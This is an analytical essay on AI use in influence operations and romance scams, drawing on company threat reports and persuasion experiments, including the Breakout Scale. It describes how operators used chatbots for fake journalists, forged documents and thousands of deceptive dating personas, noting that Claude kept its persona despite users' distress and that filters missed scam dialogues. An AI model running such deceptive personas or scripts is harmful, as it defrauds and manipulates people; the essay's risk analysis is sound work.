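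Two company reports from autumn 2026 describe four operations in enough detail to distinguish people's work from the AI's. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under invented names. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September, includes a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters and a one-person operation in Bangladesh. Both companies describe customers they caught, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so the four cases are better evidence of what is possible than of how common such operations are.

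### How investigators grade reach

Investigators often grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. Its six categories measure how far a message has spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

| Category | How far the message has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no sign that outsiders picked it up |
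| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or some breakout on a single platform |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some breakout to real audiences |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into news outlets |
| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person repeats it or responds to it |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The categories describe where a message went, not whether anyone believed it or voted differently. An operation that placed a newspaper column that 500 people read and dismissed could therefore rank higher (Category 4) than a campaign that changed 5,000 votes through posts on one platform (Category 2). Grading this way is practical because investigators can find a published article in minutes. To measure changed votes, they would have to compare voters who saw the material with similar voters who didn't, and they rarely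 know who saw it.

The grade also depends on the furthest point the message reached, so a remark by one politician can raise an operation by several categories. Investigators also sometimes have to rely on the operators' own claims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* revisited Stop News, a Russian operation whose earlier Category 3 rating was based on media partnerships that were probably fictional.

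### Dark Clark

OpenAI named the Russian operation Dark Clark after Mia Clark, an invented person whose name the operators used to employ people. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) lists Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru among the operation's targets. Much of the activity seemed designed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some of it to influence domestic politics.

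Under the name Mia Clark, the operators hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work for the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. OpenAI believes the researchers did not know they were working for Russians. They worked in good faith and wrote much of the centre's output, which Lautman puts at more than 60 articles.

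The operators described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork, such as reports to unnamed superiors about what they had achieved. KPBS (2025) reported that the people behind Sneer Review, an operation that OpenAI exposed in 2025, also used OpenAI's tools to write a performance review of their own operation.

Making campaign material with AI was a minority of Dark Clark's work, but the material had some effect. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Antoniuk notes that at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

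The episode behind the high rating began in May 2026, when, by their own account, the operators posed as a regional education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and many Poles still revile him. NPR found that a Peruvian outlet had reported on one such event at a school. A Polish news report about it followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

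OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. But people did nearly everything that got the story from Lima to a European politician. A school held a real event, reporters in two countries wrote about it, and the politician responded to an existing Polish grievance. ChatGPT may have helped word the emails to the schools, but a Spanish speaker could have written them in an afternoon. Without ChatGPT, the operators would have sent their superiors worse reports and had fewer forgeries, but the events in Peru would probably have gone ahead.

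Dark Clark is therefore weak evidence against the general reading, even though it has the highest rating of the four. A counterexample needs an AI that made a difference to the damage, and an operation can involve AI and do damage without the AI contributing much to it.

The operators' reports are also unreliable. OpenAI warned that the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The school event and the Polish reaction are better supported because anyone can look up the press coverage. It is harder to know how many other schools took part, or whether anyone in Peru thought worse of Ukraine afterwards.

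The operators may have had a large organisation behind them. OpenAI found signs of a connection to Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in the operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, but couldn't establish that Politology was responsible. Lautman describes a separate investigation by the journalism group Forbidden Stories, which identified more than 60 Politology operatives who recruited journalists, paid local media to publish stories and worked with politicians. If the connection is real, Dark Clark had access to experienced staff and contacts that a chatbot can't provide.

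### Bogus Bylines

ChatGPT was more important in the Iranian operation, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines. The operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under those names to small and medium-sized online outlets, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to check and revise the articles and to write the cover letters to editors (Iran Journal, *Erfundene Journalisten*, 2026).

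OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or syndicated under the seven names in about a dozen outlets. They date from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after the war began in 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). One of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, was presented as an American freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper ran a Hoskins column warning Americans about the consequences of the war. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in the UK-based Middle East Monitor, according to NPR.

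Some of these placements were easier to get than they sound. Hoskins also appeared on Daily Kos, an American political site, but in its community section, where anyone can sign up and post without prior staff review. OpenAI's total also includes syndicated copies. Editors must therefore have read a piece and chosen to run it fewer than 100 times, and judging how convincing the pitches were would also require knowing how many pitches editors rejected.

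The volume was also modest. A hundred articles in about fifteen months is six or seven a month, or roughly one for each invented journalist. One fluent freelancer could have written them all, but the operators probably didn't have one or didn't want to pay for one. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because it helped them produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Linvill thought an Iranian operation like this would have struggled much more to do this a few years earlier.

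In August, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that included a website for a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the site, where some articles seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One article refers to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", leaving the Russian word for traffic light untranslated. Germans named the traffic light coalition after its parties' colours, so an editor familiar with Germany would have noticed the mistake.

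Bogus Bylines had continuity because its operators kept using the same author names. An editor who has published one column by Hoskins has a reason to open the next email from Hoskins, and a reader who looks up the name finds earlier work. ChatGPT didn't have to remember any of this. The operators also planned the campaign, possibly for a client. OpenAI thought it looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but couldn't identify the firm.

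The same operators had ChatGPT write batches of short social media comments in English and Persian. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated them Category 2 and the articles Category 4.

### A platform in Malaysia and one person in Bangladesh

In Anthropic's two cases, software replaced more of the staff. The first was a commercial platform with about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. Running that many accounts by hand would take a large staff, because people would have to keep track of each account's persona and what it had already said. The operators used AI to build software that did this instead. Because a database can store these records, a model that answers one short request at a time can still serve a campaign that lasts for months.

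This case offers some support for the coupling claim. Building a platform is a software project, and time horizons measure how well models handle software projects. A model with a longer horizon can build a better platform with less help, so a threshold on autonomy might give some warning of this kind of tool. The warning would be indirect, because the operators need to build the platform only once and could instead buy one or hire a programmer. The Malaysian platform reached only Category 2 despite its 1,000 accounts.

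One person ran the Bangladeshi operation, which reached Category 3. That person used 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 false stories, with a short script replacing most of the labour. The script only carried out a list of instructions in order, so the person still had to decide what the campaign was for and notice when public attention had moved on.

Anthropic found no sign that either operation used its strongest models. The misuse in its report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case involving the more capable Fable or Mythos class. That case was distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. In Anthropic's tests, even Opus 5 fell well short of running an influence operation autonomously, so a threshold set at that level of autonomy would have flagged neither operation.

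The table sets out the division of labour, with the two halves of the Iranian operation listed separately.

| Operation | What people did | What AI did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Chose the targets, hired and paid researchers, deceived schools | Wrote reports to superiors and some forged material | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Invented the journalists, chose the subjects, approached outlets | Revised articles and drafted pitches | 4 |
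| Bogus Bylines, comments | Chose the topics | Wrote comments in batches | 2 |
| Malaysian platform | Set the aim and ran the business | Helped build the software that kept the campaign going | 2 |
| Bangladeshi operation | One person set the aim and ran the accounts | Produced false stories, with a script in place of staff | 3 |

### Persuasive writing, volume or access

These operations owed most of their reach to people who had access to editors and audiences, and less to how persuasive the AI's writing was or how much of it there was.

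Volume was not decisive, since seven invented journalists went further than a thousand Malaysian accounts. The Iranian comments are further evidence, because they got almost no attention even though they came from the same operators and chatbot as the articles. That comparison is imperfect because a comment and a long article are different kinds of writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides a better one from Fish Food, an operation linked to the Russian media network Rybar. Some of its AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI.

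Bot Mutiny reports the same pattern across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years. Those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Antoniuk notes that one outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Only a fraction of them will have seen any given article, but a new account starts with no followers.

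Operators can also gain credibility by using experts' names without their knowledge. The International Burke Institute listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, among its affiliates. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site. It reached the lower end of Category 3. Most of its posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

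The Bangladeshi case suggests that volume still has some value. Suppose that each false story has a small chance q of being picked up by outsiders, and that the stories succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of n stories breaks out is then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each story has a 1% chance of breaking out (q = 1%), ten stories have about a 10% chance of producing a breakout, and 300 have about a 95% chance. A writer no better than before could therefore reach real audiences just by publishing more stories, and one success would raise the rating because the Breakout Scale records the furthest point reached. But stories often fail for a shared reason. If they all come from accounts that nobody follows, q is close to zero for every story, and extra stories barely raise the chance of a breakout. That may be what happened to the Malaysian platform.

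Persuasiveness is the hardest of the three to judge. In Bogus Bylines, the AI's writing had to be good enough to persuade editors, and in a number of cases it evidently was. Whether it changed readers' views of the war is unknown. The articles' rating did not depend on readers agreeing with them.

### Does AI only make old propaganda cheaper?

A defender of the coupling claim can reply that none of this is new. Spies and propagandists used fake journalists long before chatbots existed, and NPR reports that OpenAI compared Dark Clark's think tank with a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet. OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". On this view, AI has made it easier to produce text, which was never scarce.

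The argument has held up well. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), the company's first detailed account of influence operations on its services, found that those services had not significantly increased the operators' audiences. None of the five operations rose above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, explained why in an interview for KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. He said AI helped operators write more and translate better, but didn't solve their main problem, which was distributing the material to people in a way that seemed credible. He also warned against complacency.

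By October 2026 the highest rating had risen from 2 to 5, but part of the rise could come from having looked at more operations. If one operation in 30 reaches Category 5, a sample of five has only about a 16% chance of containing one, so OpenAI could easily have missed such an operation in 2024 even if nothing had changed since. Dark Clark also fits the distribution objection fairly well, because its reach came from schools, reporters and a politician. The Malaysian platform and a Chinese campaign against American data centres fit it too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful breakout in the Chinese campaign, although the campaign took up concerns about energy prices that many Americans already had.

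The objection that AI solves the problem of writing but not of distribution applies less well to Bogus Bylines. It holds for fake accounts, because nobody sees a post from an account with no followers, however well written it is. But small news outlets accept articles from strangers and judge them largely on the writing, so an operator who can send them fluent, well-edited English can get distribution in return. Here AI seems to have helped with distribution, which Nimmo called the main problem, at least for outlets whose editors don't check who their contributors are.

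The word "only" in the objection also needs defending, because cheaper production can lead to campaigns that would not otherwise exist, even if the propaganda itself is the same. Suppose a campaign is worth $5,000 to the person who wants it. If it takes $20,000 of staff time, nobody runs it, but if it takes $1,000, somebody probably does. Cheaper production can also bring in people who could never have managed a staff. A small example is a lone operator in Bangladesh with at least 300 false stories and some real readers.

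Governments gain less from AI planning. OpenAI's February report describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who took part in what the user called "cyber special operations", which involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against the Japanese prime minister, and it refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. An organisation of that size has plenty of planners, so it makes little difference whether a model helps with planning or refuses.

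Making false stories easier to produce helps an influence operation only up to a point. Editors who receive ten times as many pitches from strangers will become more suspicious of all strangers, including honest freelancers. Audiences have limited time to read, so if false stories became much more common, they would mostly compete with each other. Using AI can also leave a trail. Linvill pointed out that the Russian operators were caught partly because they wanted to save themselves work.

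My reading of these cases would be that the objection is mostly right about fake accounts and mostly wrong about small news outlets.

The four operations show that people can do the planning and use AI to write the text, but they provide little evidence of how much damage this can do. None is known to have changed an election or cost anyone their savings.

### Less human labour, with or without autonomy

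Human labour varies greatly across these cases. Dark Clark had salaried researchers, while the Bangladeshi operation had one person. Someone could see this as the start of a trend in which people do less and less until the AI does everything. On that view, human planning is a stage on the way to autonomy, and a company could reasonably keep its attention on full autonomy.

AI can reduce the human labour in an influence operation either by working autonomously over a long horizon or by doing a short task many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person needs an hour to write and post a false story. Three hundred stories would take 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work. If a script and a chatbot cut the person's share to five minutes a story, the total falls to 25 hours, about 8% of the original. That is below Anthropic's 10% limit on human oversight for Tier 2, if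 the limit refers to a share of working time. The operation would still not meet Tier 2's other conditions, but the saving in labour doesn't depend on long-horizon autonomy, because the model writes each story as a separate short task.

Labour can also fall because an agent takes over the decisions. If readers lose interest in a subject, an autonomous agent would notice and switch to another, whereas a script keeps producing stories about it until a person intervenes. Of the five functions, a script can take over delivery and some of the memory, but people still do the planning and most of the adaptation.

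AI already does more of the work in cyberattacks than in influence operations. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Influence operations may follow, though probably more slowly, because their results are harder to check. An agent learns at once whether a stolen password works, and so whether to try something else, but it gets no such signal about whether a planted column has influenced readers.

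Defenders of the coupling claim could count the Bangladeshi script as a primitive form of autonomy, but the claim would then cover autonomy that is neither long-horizon nor a property of the model. A company that took this view would have to start worrying about persuasion at a level of autonomy that chatbots passed years ago.

### Human planners have human aims

All four operations are cases of misuse. They are a reason to measure persuasion before models become highly autonomous, but they provide little evidence about a model with its own aims.

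Dark Clark reports that researchers at the Social Research Center took instructions and wages from Mia Clark, who didn't exist, and apparently never suspected it. A model with money and an email account might recruit people in the same way to do much of the work it couldn't do itself. But someone had to pose as Mia Clark for as long as the centre ran, setting the work, paying the salaries and keeping the story consistent. A model in that position would need long-horizon autonomy, as the lone-AI reading holds.

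## Romance scams that combine scripts, staff and chatbots

A defender of the coupling claim can accept that people can direct mass posting and still object that building trust is different. Unlike three hundred false stories, which are separate jobs, a relationship that grows over six weeks looks more like one long job because each conversation depends on the earlier ones. On this view, an AI that can't pursue a goal for six weeks shouldn't be able to build such a relationship.

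Romance fraud is a good test of this objection because its victims come to trust a stranger over weeks or months and often lose a lot of money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public, puts losses to romance and confidence scams at $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Many scams now combine romance with investment. In what researchers call romance-baiting, the fraudster wins the victim's affection and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency platform. The FBI counts cryptocurrency investment fraud separately, at $7.2 billion, and some of it starts on dating apps.

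### Inside the scam compounds

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders of the scam industry in Southeast Asia, including 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work. The scams they described have three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then chat with the remaining targets every day for weeks or months, posing as someone attractive and successful. Finally, senior staff persuade the target to put money into a fake platform, show invented profits, and keep asking for more until the target runs out of money or gives up.

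*Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a scam site of about 197 acres. Gressel and colleagues mapped a smaller operation, a division of about 300 people in Myanmar. There, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages of the scam, which consist almost entirely of text conversation. The other 13% managed the business, took the money, laundered it and ran the technical systems. These figures come from one division, so they are only a rough guide to the industry.

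The companies had designed the conversational work to demand little of the worker, supplying personas, training and dialogues to copy and paste. Several workers might play the same persona, and once a target trusted it, they had to pass the target to a senior colleague. No worker had to remember the whole relationship, because the company kept records of it. Reuters reporters who entered an abandoned compound in Cambodia found profiles of targets, one of which listed a bank balance, near scripts for love scams, according to DVB's *Scammers' abandoned compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* (2026).

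A trafficked worker running a romance scam mostly answers the latest message and looks up the next step in a playbook. The worker can therefore build a victim's trust over six weeks without planning the whole campaign.

| Stage | Staff | Script | Stored notes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Approach strangers, drop poor prospects | Opening messages, what to find out | The target's job, family and means | Varies and translates greetings |
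| Building trust | Chat daily, appear on rare video calls | The persona's life story, what to discuss and when | Chat history | Translates, adjusts tone, drafts replies |
| Taking the money | Senior staff improvise and judge how far to push | Standard reasons for further payments | What the target has paid and might still pay | Some translation and drafting |

The last column reflects how workers had begun to use AI. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about this from late 2024, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT every day. Under 35% described trials of further automation, such as one worker using a model to reply to several targets at once. None described a model that handled the whole trust-building stage. The main reason insiders gave was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

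### Date Bait

In February 2026, OpenAI described a more automated scam that it named Date Bait. The scam very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia with paid social media advertisements for a fake dating and escort service. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of relationship the man wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

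On Telegram, the receptionist's messages, some automated and some sent by staff using ChatGPT, became more romantic and more explicit. Once the man trusted the receptionist, a staff member playing a "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each costing more than the last. The scammers then invented a final, larger fee. After he had paid as much as he could, they blocked him and marked the case as closed.

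The scammers coordinated the operation through written reports. They had ChatGPT produce daily summaries that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount they hoped to take at the end. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of departments with names like "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". OpenAI compared the operation to a sales programme. A sales firm can keep a customer for years without any one employee remembering the customer's history, and Date Bait handled its victims similarly.

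OpenAI thought the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI couldn't verify. If they took $5,000 a day from 300 victims a month, the average victim lost about $500. One letter was a demand for 20.5 million rupiah, roughly $1,200 (OpenAI's report gives $12,000, which appears to be an error). These sums are far below the average loss in the FBI's figures, and the tasks may have taken days rather than months. Date Bait is therefore good evidence that a fraud can pass a victim between a chatbot and several members of staff, but weaker evidence that it can build deep trust.

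A later case is closer to the classic romance scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet, where some users held long romantic conversations under false identities and others used dating personas to introduce fake investments. People ran these conversations themselves, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and its messages mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars, again without independent confirmation.

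### Dating apps full of AI personas

AI did much more of the talking in the operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and generated about 2.36 million messages.

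Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. Gig workers ran the rest. They took the video calls and followed users on social media, so that anyone who asked for proof of a real person could get it from one of them. The workers hardly had to write anything themselves, because a weaker model suggested three replies to each message and they tapped one.

Nobody supervised Claude's conversations message by message, and Anthropic describes the personas as running autonomously. But the studio had set the course of each conversation in advance, instructing every persona to follow a fixed sequence of stages and deflect requests for photos or calls. Separate software faked likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Claude could work unattended for two weeks without planning that far ahead, because each reply was a short task and the studio's instructions defined its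 purpose.

The studio also avoided the hardest part of a romance scam, which is persuading someone to hand over their savings. Its users had to buy coins to keep matching and chatting, so it earned a little from each continued conversation and didn't need a skilled closer. This probably limits the loss per person, but Anthropic published no figure for losses and didn't name the studio (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局*, 2026). Anthropic's investigation is the only source for this account.

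The number of people reached is easier to judge than how deeply they were involved. The messages average at most about 94 per user, or under seven a day, and a user might have spread them over several personas, but some people must have talked far more. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

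### A week with an AI partner

Neither company could measure how much the victims trusted the AI. Gressel and colleagues studied this in an experiment on the trust-building stage. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI. The relationships were platonic, and both partners followed a seven-day agenda that the researchers adapted from scammers' playbooks.

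The AI partner shows in detail how software can turn a week-long relationship into short tasks:

1. Each morning the software assembled a new prompt with the persona's life story, that day's agenda, a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages.
2. When the volunteer wrote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet composed a reply from that prompt.
3. The software broke the reply into shorter texts, added small typing errors and delayed it by a few minutes.
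4. If the volunteer went quiet, another model judged whether they had said goodbye, and if not, the software sent a light message to restart the conversation.

On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. This stood in for the fake investment platform.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more than the human on the combined measure (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both partners equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher on reliability and on a scale designed for online trust, but chance could more easily explain those differences. About 46% installed the app for the AI and 18% for the human.

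The trust scores are a firmer finding than the compliance percentages, which with 22 people mean that about ten obeyed the AI and four obeyed the human. The strength of the compliance result depends on how many of those four also obeyed the AI, because only people who obeyed one partner and not the other help to separate the two. If all four did, six people obeyed only the AI and none obeyed only the human, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If none did, the split was ten to four, and one that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

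The human partners were also a fairly weak comparison, since they came from a university, had six hours of training and lacked a real scammer's months of practice. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may have affected the result. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day and had no savings at stake, whereas real targets can stop replying. The experiment lasted a week, so it does not show whether an AI could keep up the persona for three months, although in a real compound the trust-building stage only has to last until a senior colleague takes over. These results support the modest conclusion that a scripted AI can build at least as much trust in a week as a briefly trained person can.

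This result weakens the objection. Both models in the experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are older than GPT-5, which had a time horizon of little more than two hours. The agenda and the summaries provided continuity in the relationship through the week, and a threshold on autonomy would not have flagged either model.

### How a script replaces long-range planning

People planned these scams once, in advance, and then used the plan on thousands of targets. This works because romance scams tend to follow the same course. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that uses a language model to recognise which of seven stages a suspected scam has reached, so that it can warn the user.

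A script also works because the fraudster can afford to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the remaining targets drop out at each of seven stages. The chance of getting any one person to the end is

(1/2)^7 = 1/128

or just under 1%. By the 50% standard of METR's time horizons, the model is nowhere near able to run the scam. But an operation that starts with 25,000 people would still end with about 195 victims.

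People also forgive mistakes in conversation, which weakens the comparison between persuasion and debugging. In the experiment, the AI sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, and the volunteers readily accepted an apology for being forgetful, whereas an equivalent error would have crashed a program.

The objection is stronger for the final stage. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that taking the money requires improvising and reading the victim's emotions closely, and that they would trust only their most skilled people with it. But they also described this stage as short. It requires skill at persuasion under pressure, which a test of persuasion would measure better than a test of how long a model can work alone.

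Dividing a scam into short tasks also makes it hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-baiting dialogues through three commercial content filters. One filter caught nearly all of a comparison set of tax scams, but none of the three correctly identified any of the romance dialogues. They flagged a few, but only because of innocent phrases. Anthropic had the same difficulty with the dating apps, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion product and neither the payments nor the deception was visible within a conversation.

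### How much of the loss is due to AI?

Fraudsters ran romance scams on a large scale before they had chatbots, so not all the losses can be attributed to AI. The FBI recorded $929 million in losses to romance and confidence scams, and victims reported a likely AI link for only $19 million of that, about 2%. This figure surely understates AI's involvement, since all 34 insiders used ChatGPT daily and victims have little chance of noticing. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud similarly don't realise how far AI may be involved.

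However, the use of AI in a scam is only weak evidence that the scam depended on it. A worker who polishes messages with ChatGPT might have defrauded the same person with less fluent messages. Losses to romance scams rose by 38% in a year, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, but more reporting or more workers could also explain the increase.

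*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, found that AI had caused little serious disruption in cybercrime overall. The main effects were in areas that criminals had already automated heavily, including some forms of romance scam. The study left out organised crime groups like those that run the compounds, so it may miss much of the romance-baiting business. Still, this finding fits the other evidence, because a language model is most useful to criminals who already have a process to add it to.

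These cases come much closer than covert political operations to refuting the general reading of the coupling claim. The harm to victims is severe and well documented, and AI without long-horizon autonomy now does part of the work that produces it. But there is no estimate of how many victims would have kept their money without the AI. The dating apps probably come closest to providing one, since it is hard to see how the studio could have paid people to run 4,700 personas and still made a profit, but the amount their users lost is unknown.

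### Where scripts stop working

Fraud is unusually well suited to scripts. The goal is the same for every victim, and managers can keep improving the script because payments show them right away which approaches work.

Political persuasion resembles romance scams in some ways. Canvassers already work from scripts, and a campaign could take a million voters through the same series of chats. But ballots are secret, so it is hard to tell which scripts work, and a scandal or an opponent's reply can make last week's script useless. Campaign staff could keep rewriting the script without an autonomous AI, though the campaign would save less labour than a fraud operation would.

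A script helps least with a single powerful target. A given ministry has only one head, so a fraudster's success rate of 1% is close to useless, and a clumsy attempt may put the target on guard for good. The plan also has to fit that person's rivals, ambitions and staff, so nobody can reuse it on the next target. OpenAI's February report describes an early step of this kind, in which accounts probably originating in China drafted emails to state-level American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. A template can cover a first email, but after the official replies, somebody has to think about that particular official. An intelligence officer can do this while a model drafts the messages.

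An AI with no people behind it would have to do that thinking itself, so the objection holds for an AI working alone to win over an official. The objection is weaker for an AI that targets the public, because it could follow a playbook that people had already written. But the AI would still need to open accounts, collect payments and replace whatever investigators shut down, month after month, and a courtship script wouldn't cover those tasks.

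## Many short persuasive conversations at once

Unlike a romance scammer, who needs one person's deep trust, a campaign can win an election by slightly influencing many people. The earlier example of a chatbot that talks once to each of two million voters is based on the assumptions that a short conversation changes minds at all and that two million people would agree to have one.

Experiments since 2025 have mostly settled whether short conversations change minds. They test single-shot persuasion, which means one message or one short conversation with no later contact. Unlike a static message, such as a leaflet or an ordinary campaign text, a conversation lets the model answer the reader's objections.

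### What ten minutes with a chatbot does

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on a political issue, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation. About 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate.

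Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. In the version of the study published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that these messages moved people 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. Conversations with the same models moved people about three points further, so the messages had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

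*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit from conversation. Interactive or tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments are probably the better guide, because they were large enough to detect a difference of three points reliably. But both results suggest that much of the effect comes from the arguments themselves.

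Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions about policies. In a US experiment by Lin and colleagues, described in Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their support moved by 2 to 3 points, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, bringing the total to more than 5,800 people across the three countries, according to e-mc2.gr's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports that opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by around ten points.

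The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the model argued about a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Probably few people there had thought much about psychedelics, whereas almost every American had an opinion of Trump. Most of the models' claims in these election experiments were accurate, but in all three countries the models made inaccurate claims more often when they argued for right-leaning candidates.

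These studies compared the AI with no persuasion or with a fixed text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

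| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The accuracy of the AI's claims varied widely. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so.

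In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the issues a second time. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This gives some support to the premise that serious influence takes a sustained campaign, since most of a single conversation's effect fades within a year.

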